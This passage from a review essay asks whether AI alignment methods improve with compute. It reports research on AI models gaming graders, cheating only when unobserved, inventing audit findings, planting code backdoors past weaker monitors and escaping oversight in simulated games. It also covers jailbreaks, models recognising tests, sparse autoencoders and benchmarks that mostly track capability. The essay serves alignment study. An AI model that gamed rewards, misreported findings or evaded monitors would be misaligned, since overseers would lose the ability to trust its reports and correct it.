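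They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each amount of data, they found the highest true reward that best-of-*n* could reach, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M* itself. Log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. The fitted curves also have an additive constant, so the measured rise need not be exactly 40%.

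Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward and found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not stop the decline in true reward.

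RLHF therefore improves with a larger reward model or more data, but if the reward model is held fixed, spending more compute on optimisation eventually makes the result worse. Anyone plotting a scaling curve for an alignment method has to specify where the compute goes and choose the right measure. The gold model is an incomplete measure because it leaves out the errors people make in judging what they see. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A larger reward model would predict such mistaken judgements more accurately.

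### More reasoning and more reinforcement learning

Deliberative alignment uses its extra compute when the model answers. OpenAI's researchers trained models to recall and apply the company's safety policies in their reasoning, then varied how long the o1 model could reason. With more reasoning, it resisted difficult *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) better and followed complicated style rules for sensitive advice more closely. Its results on the other safety tests stayed roughly flat, and the researchers suspected that those tests were easier and needed less reasoning. So extra reasoning helps when the policy is hard to apply, but it can't correct a mistake in the policy. The results also don't show whether a much stronger model would still follow the policy.

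Another option, which McAleer recommends, is to reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including in areas outside the training data, and most of the improvement remained under attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

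The result is encouraging for high-compute alignment, but it may depend on the model and the data. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. The main findings held on GPT-OSS-20B after only 100 training steps, each with 512 attempts, but the effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve. Both explanations suggest that stronger models need better training situations as well as more of them.

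### Guards and Houdinis

Neither experiment shows whether a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. They played language models of different abilities against each other in both roles and gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

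1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to be flat for models too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line, and level off once play was perfect. The slope of the line resembles a scaling exponent because it shows how much each side's rating rises with general ability. As models get stronger, oversight gets easier if the Guards' slope is steeper, and harder if the Houdinis' slope is steeper.

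| Game | The Guard's task | Guards' skill as ability grows | Houdinis' skill as ability grows | Oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among six players | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

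The last column gives the calculated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini's general rating is 400 points above the first Guard's. Debate has the desired pattern, but its 51.7% is barely above the 50% that a judge would get by picking sides at random. On one of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used for debate, better judges gained almost nothing.

In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards, which supports Brown's view that monitoring can be the easier task. But general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, so the Houdinis should eventually gain the advantage, as McAleer expects. Stronger Houdinis did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

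The success rates in the table allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Suppose that the final Houdini is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in skill at the game, and that both roles gain one point of skill for each point of ability. If the first Guard oversees the final Houdini directly, it succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each Guard has a 200-point advantage in skill and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. Six steps raise this to 76%, but beyond that the extra chances to fail outweigh the Guards' larger advantage at each step. Adding steps helps here because the game favours Guards at equal ability. If it favours Houdinis, more steps usually lower the chance of success.

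Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation treats the steps as independent, while real failures could compound. They also prompted the Houdinis to misbehave, and talking about escape in a story is very different from escaping. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of real risk. The large differences in slope between games are more useful. They suggest that whether oversight scales depends heavily on the task, and developers can measure this for a new task before relying on oversight there.

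An overseer can also be trained with more compute. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to investigate other models with hidden behaviours. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6, and raised very few false alarms. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) plans to train a large model on a vast collection of experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions about that model's behaviour.

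But an overseer can learn to exploit its training rewards, just as the model it oversees can. With Rosu and Wang's first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations worked better. A monitor can also become useless during training because the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

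### Learning to please the grader

More reinforcement learning may also change why a model behaves well. *Reward-seeking* means working out what the grader will reward and acting on it. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. For example, a model that seeks reward may refrain from cheating on a programming test because it expects to be caught. Its behaviour looks perfectly aligned until it concludes that nobody is checking.

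This makes reward-seeking hard to measure, since a model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do the task well usually act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and papers according to which graders reward a feature *f*, while the developer prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is

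rate of *f* when the grader likes it − rate of *f* when the developer likes it.

The feature could be as trivial as a way of writing loops in Python. If the first copy used it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that always followed the grader's preference would score 100, one that always followed the developer's would score −100, and one that ignored both would score 0.

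Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run. The gaps stayed small when they set other authorities against one another, such as users against developers, so the model had not simply become more obedient. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. What the model believed the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether the late version kept its promise than on whether the early version did.

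The measure seems sound, since the average gap was 86 points for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards, against 33 for the unmodified model. But the o3 experiment followed only one run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blog post by vigji (2026), tested for the same effect in published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but there will be little evidence about how often it does until someone measures the gap in more runs.

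Theory suggests that the variety of training tasks matters as well as the amount of compute. A trick that works on one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will reward, can be reinforced on every task. *Physics of RL* shows in a toy model that reward-seeking can prevail even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it prevails and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on log-log axes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, with the aim of letting researchers test such arguments empirically.

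If varied training does encourage reward-seeking, that is a problem for high-compute alignment, because developers also rely on variety to make good behaviour generalise. Favouring better traits in earlier training might help, since in Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the traits that spread during reinforcement learning tend to be those the model already had. Task quality matters too. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models often learned to exploit loopholes in their training environments without being told to, and repairing a loophole removes that particular incentive.

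Reward-seeking also makes it harder to tell whether a model whose benchmark scores rise with compute has become safer. Jagadeesh and colleagues' models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, but a model that had only become better at guessing what graders want would probably improve on them too. Their models kept most of their gains under adversarial pressure, which is some evidence of a deeper change, though a reward-seeker might recognise such pressure as another test. Measuring the grader gap before and after this kind of training would help to distinguish a deeper change from better guessing.

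## What did scaling sparse autoencoders show?

*Interpretability* researchers examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers, hoping to learn whether its goal is to get reward or to do the task well. In 2024, researchers found a clean scaling curve for the field's most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder. Few alignment methods have one, so sparse autoencoders are a good test of whether a method that scales well on an agreed measure also becomes more useful.

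### Rebuilding activity from a few features

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a long vector of numbers, and the individual numbers seldom match a recognisable concept. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, this is because the network represents more concepts than the vector has entries, giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Interpreting the vector would then require finding those directions.

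A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to learn them. Its *encoder* turns an activity vector *x* into a much longer list of feature activities *z*, and its *decoder* rebuilds the vector from that list:

*z* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_pre

*W*_enc and *W*_dec are learned matrices, *b*_pre and *b*_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

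‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *z*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero, and *λ* sets the strength of this penalty.

In an invented example with three numbers and no offsets, the activity vector is (2.1, 1.8, 2.2). A "bridge" feature has the direction (1, 0, 0) and a "San Francisco" feature has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The encoder gives them activities of 2 and 3 and leaves every other feature at zero. The decoder then produces

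2 · (1, 0, 0) + 3 · (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1.8, 2.4).

The squared error is 0.05. With *λ* = 0.01 the penalty is also 0.05, so the loss is 0.10. A person could guess from the two features that the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn, and it can use extra compute to learn more features or train on more text. In both respects it is the kind of general method Sutton recommends.

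### The scaling results of 2024

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract readable features from a one-layer language model. After this result, the company's researchers felt that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science".

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders of three sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. A feature counted as "dead" if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

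| Features | Dead features | Features into which "San Francisco" split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

All three autoencoders used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The loss fell roughly as a power law in compute. Some features were very specific. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

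Even the largest autoencoder lacked features for many concepts the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in that autoencoder. Rarer concepts needed larger autoencoders. An autoencoder would need on the order of a billion live features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

OpenAI published its results the following month in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024). The team trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* most active features and sets the rest to zero. With TopK and two changes to training, only 7% of the features in the largest autoencoder were dead.

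For autoencoders trained until they stopped improving, they fitted a law that, with its constants rounded, is

*L*(*n*, *k*) = 0.61 · *k*^0.26 · *n*^(−(0.017 + 0.042 log *k*)) + 0.27 · *k*^(−0.085).

*L* is the reconstruction error as a share of the error from always guessing the average activity, and *n* is the number of features. The last term is an irreducible error, perhaps due to noise in the activity. These are the errors the law gives:

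| Features | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Other measures also generally improved with autoencoder size. Across 61 test sets, larger autoencoders were more likely to have a single feature that matched a known property, such as sentiment or language. Simple word patterns also explained their features better. But larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error and had worse scaling exponents.

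How good the reconstructions seem depends heavily on the comparison. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity in one layer with the version rebuilt by their largest autoencoder and measured how well the model still predicted text. The rebuilt activity recovered 98.2% of the performance lost by setting the layer's activity to zero, which ruins the model. But the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

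Both teams knew that reconstruction was a proxy measure, and Templeton and colleagues called their loss a proxy. An infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token would explain nothing, but Gao and colleagues pointed out that it could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible vector its own feature.

### Harmful prompts and simple probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests. They compared them with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the activity vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. A linear probe needs labelled examples but very little compute.

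The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some of the harmful test prompts contained jailbreaks absent from the training set. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as putting it in capitals. The team expected the autoencoder to do better on this test, because a detector that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

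The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was over 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training set. A detector that used about 20 features fit it and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

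Part of the reason was that the autoencoder's reconstruction lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the original ones, its performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) covered many more classification tasks and reached a similar result. Autoencoders sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual data sets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing once the researchers found a strong baseline, much as the early lead of capsule networks did.

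Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on sparse autoencoders because of this and similar work elsewhere. They cautioned that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal autoencoder might do worse than a probe on this test. Still, they thought that if the method were a major advance, it should be easier to find tasks where it outperforms other methods.

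### Why low error can mislead

The sparsity constraint can make features less meaningful. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" would have to activate both whenever a text mentions a pig. It can activate just one by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig" instead. This is called *feature absorption*. A feature that seems to mark words starting with S may activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5% that other features have absorbed. Monitoring that relied on such a feature would have gaps that the reconstruction error does not reveal.

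*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures, including absorption. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train smaller sets of features nested inside larger ones, were slightly worse at reconstruction but the best on five of the eight measures, and their lead grew with size.

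However, the alternatives to reconstruction error also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's evaluations. Two of them remove the features linked to one concept and check what else changes. Both could give worse scores the longer an autoencoder trained, and they account for two of Matryoshka's five wins. Chanin also trained four slightly different Matryoshka designs three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This helps explain why researchers kept using reconstruction error, since it is precise and most measures of usefulness are noisy.

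Artificial data avoids this difficulty because the experimenter knows which features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Many different sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors about equally well, so a low error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right set. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real language models than from this artificial data, but the result shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove the features are meaningful.

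Another check is to apply the same method to an untrained network. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because the standard analysis did not correct for making many comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in AI, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A convincing description of a feature is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to an untrained network. Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, gives better evidence, because changing an arbitrary direction is unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge.

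### Finding what nobody was looking for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that critics tested them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), accept that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts. If you want to detect harmful intent, for example, you can label examples and train a probe. They argue that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to label, such as when auditing a model or studying a large collection of text.

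In the DeepMind experiment, for example, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues corrected this flaw before the main test, which also helped the linear probe. They doubted they would have noticed it with probes alone, unless they had read through the data. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar discoveries with simple methods, so even here the advantage of sparse autoencoders may be mostly convenience.

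The 2024 scaling curves correctly showed that larger sparse autoencoders rebuilt activity better, and larger ones were usually better by OpenAI's other measures too. But the curves compared sparse autoencoders only with one another. They could help researchers choose between designs, and Gao and colleagues found that TopK scaled more steeply than the standard version. A linear probe doesn't rebuild activity, so it couldn't be plotted on these curves, and they couldn't show that a probe would be better at detecting harm.

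A method can therefore scale smoothly on a proxy measure without becoming correspondingly useful. Optimising too much against a reward model makes the true result worse. The evidence against sparse autoencoders is milder, because it shows only that they did worse than a method that needs little compute, not that results got worse as the autoencoders got larger. None of these downstream tests fitted a curve of usefulness against compute, so a much larger autoencoder might still catch up on some tasks.

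### The return to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He is discussing the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. If these neurons are readable, researchers can study the network directly, without training a second one to interpret it.

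In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern networks. He also thinks that many seemingly unrelated jobs developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

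Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how one defines a single job and how many weak activations one counts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes.

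Other work supports parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. In Llama 3.1, one neuron fires both on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on references to the writer of the Bible's fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

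This is hard to reconcile with Templeton and colleagues, who compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features clearly more interpretable. The results may differ because they judged neurons by the text that activated them. It may also matter where superposition occurs. The autoencoders of 2024 worked on the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to be compressed there but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream has less room and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, autoencoders would still be useful on the residual stream even if MLP neurons are readable.

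Neurons may also get harder to use as models grow, because a person would have far more of them to read, even if each one were perfectly readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts of one mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token when allowed the same rise in loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold.

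Neurons have so far done respectably on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped auditors find hidden behaviours. Because neurons need no extra training, they are also a natural baseline for any future sparse autoencoder.

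Shone and Dunlap note that most laboratories' tools are still built on learned features, on directions in the residual stream, or on separate models that describe activity in words. As recently as August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treated neurons as mixtures of concepts and described autoencoder-like methods as a way to separate them. In January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced that Google DeepMind, despite its negative results, had worked with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia on Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the autoencoder collection used in its harmful-prompt test. The boom in sparse autoencoders began in 2023, so no one can say until 2028 whether they have met the five-year standard.

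## Should alignment methods without a scaling measure be dropped?

Sparse autoencoders at least had a scaling curve, even if it measured reconstruction instead of usefulness, but many alignment methods have none. Someone who takes the bitter lesson seriously might therefore propose dropping any alignment method that doesn't improve with compute on an agreed measure. This goes further than the sweet lesson, which recommends methods that scale but doesn't say to abandon the rest.

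The main argument for dropping alignment methods without a scaling measure is that work on them may be wasted. Some flaws disappear as models get larger, so techniques for fixing them will soon be unnecessary. Other techniques work on today's models but fail on stronger ones. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use Sutton's essay to argue that safety researchers should leave problems that scaling will probably solve and work on those that will remain or get worse. They also propose judging a new technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, because researchers could then move on to other problems.

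A scaling curve can also give early warning that a method may stop working. Engels and colleagues found that weak models still stopped about half of the strongest models' attempts to hide a flaw in code, but the slopes suggested that this would not last. A developer who knew only the current success rate might rely on such monitoring until it failed.

### A rising score can mislead

*Safetywashing* also contains the best evidence against applying the filter naively. Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability:

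1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variation and served as each model's capability score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with higher always meaning safer.
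4. They did the same with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate.

They counted a correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These are selected results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 | 0.92 |
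| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
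| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied mostly tracked capability. A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the two. Suppose one model always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. A second model always claims 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time. It is less well calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.0575, where lower is better. The score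 splits into two terms:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy · (1 − accuracy)

For the second model, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.0475. The second term rewards a model for being right very often, whatever confidence it states. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at about 0.96, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated with it at 0.20.

For the filter, the danger is that a method's curve may rise only because the models underneath are improving. In this invented example, a technique raises a safety score at three model sizes:

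| Model | Score without the technique | Score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Medium | 65 | 74 | 9 |
| Large | 80 | 83 | 3 |

The score with the technique climbs steadily, so the technique would pass the filter even as it became useless. The filter could also reject a useful technique. More capable models in the study were more sycophantic, so a technique that held sycophancy constant would prevent more of it in each larger model, but its curve would be flat and it would fail the filter.

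The remedy is to compare each method with its best simpler rival at several levels of compute, as with capability methods. For a safety technique, the first rival is the same model without it. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would last, because later researchers tend to ignore such norms once a benchmark becomes popular, so they prefer measures that exclude capability by design. Their doubt is a good reason to distrust comparisons between companies' published scores, but a laboratory deciding whether to keep its own technique can easily test the same model with and without it.

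The correlations call for some caution because the models date from 2024 or earlier. The developers with the most compute may also have done the most safety training, so compute alone may not have produced the higher scores. A low correlation also doesn't make a benchmark good. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that when a company reports good results on alignment benchmarks, outsiders can hardly tell whether the model just learned to game them in training. Comparing versions with and without a technique wouldn't settle that, because the model might have learned the gaming from the technique.

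### Failures that are rare or hidden

Researchers can plot a scaling curve only for failures that happen often enough to measure. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of catching it. Finding no failures in that test shows only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300. If people give the model ten million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day.

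More testing helps with rare failures, but it doesn't help when a model behaves well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may notice tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a smooth curve fitted to smaller models would give no warning.

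Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

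A year earlier, METR (2025) had reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4. It agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's capabilities were limited, but thought the model could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. Relying on limited capabilities is uncomfortable because models become more capable with more compute.

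A defender of the filter can fairly reply that methods without a measure are no better when a failure can't be observed, because nobody can show that they prevent it. The usual answer is to measure a substitute. For example, Rosu and Wang planted a hidden behaviour in a model and tested whether an auditor could find it. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, though.

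Combining many imperfect tests can also create false confidence. If five tests would each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would miss it once in 3,125 cases. If the tests shared a mistaken assumption, that rate could be as high as one in five. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that AI systems doing alignment research could produce badly misleading safety assessments in this way, even if none is trying to sabotage the work. The systems would share weights and training data, and their experiments would share methods and assumptions.

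### Work that doesn't need a curve

Some valuable work doesn't improve with compute. The formula that splits the Brier score into components is a few lines of algebra, and researchers can use it to decide which measure of calibration to trust. Højmark and colleagues' test for reward-seeking would also be useful even if its accuracy never improved, as long as it kept working on stronger models.

New concepts are harder to score in advance. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a LessWrong post presenting Bowkis and colleagues' argument, gives an example from aviation. In the 1980s and 1990s, engineers had many measures of an autopilot's reliability, including formal verification, but aircraft still flew into the ground while the autopilot did what its specification required. Human factors researchers had to introduce concepts such as *mode confusion*, in which pilots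 misunderstand what the automation is doing. Better scores on the existing measures would not have revealed the problem, because those measures didn't test whether meeting the specification was enough.

The discussion under *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that ordinary experimental science depends on conceptual questions, such as whether an experiment measures what the researcher thinks it does, and that feedback from experiments doesn't reliably teach a system to ask them. A filter that excluded conceptual work would therefore also prevent the development of better measures.

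Proofs, concepts and tests can also go out of date. A proof, for example, holds only while its assumptions do, and a stronger model may break them. This is a better reply than exempting such work from the rule because it is a tool for studying alignment rather than a method. Checking whether a system behaves as intended is part of what people want from alignment research, and a rule that exempted everything that doesn't scale would exclude little.

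### What a measure makes possible

The best argument for having a measure is that researchers, or machines, can use it to search for better methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier results, propose a training method and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result.

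For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method could not do well by fixing only one. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The program rejected methods that clearly damaged general capability.

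The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. The leading method for each failure beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The results didn't generalise when agents optimised against only one benchmark, so a single scaling measure would probably have been a poor guide.

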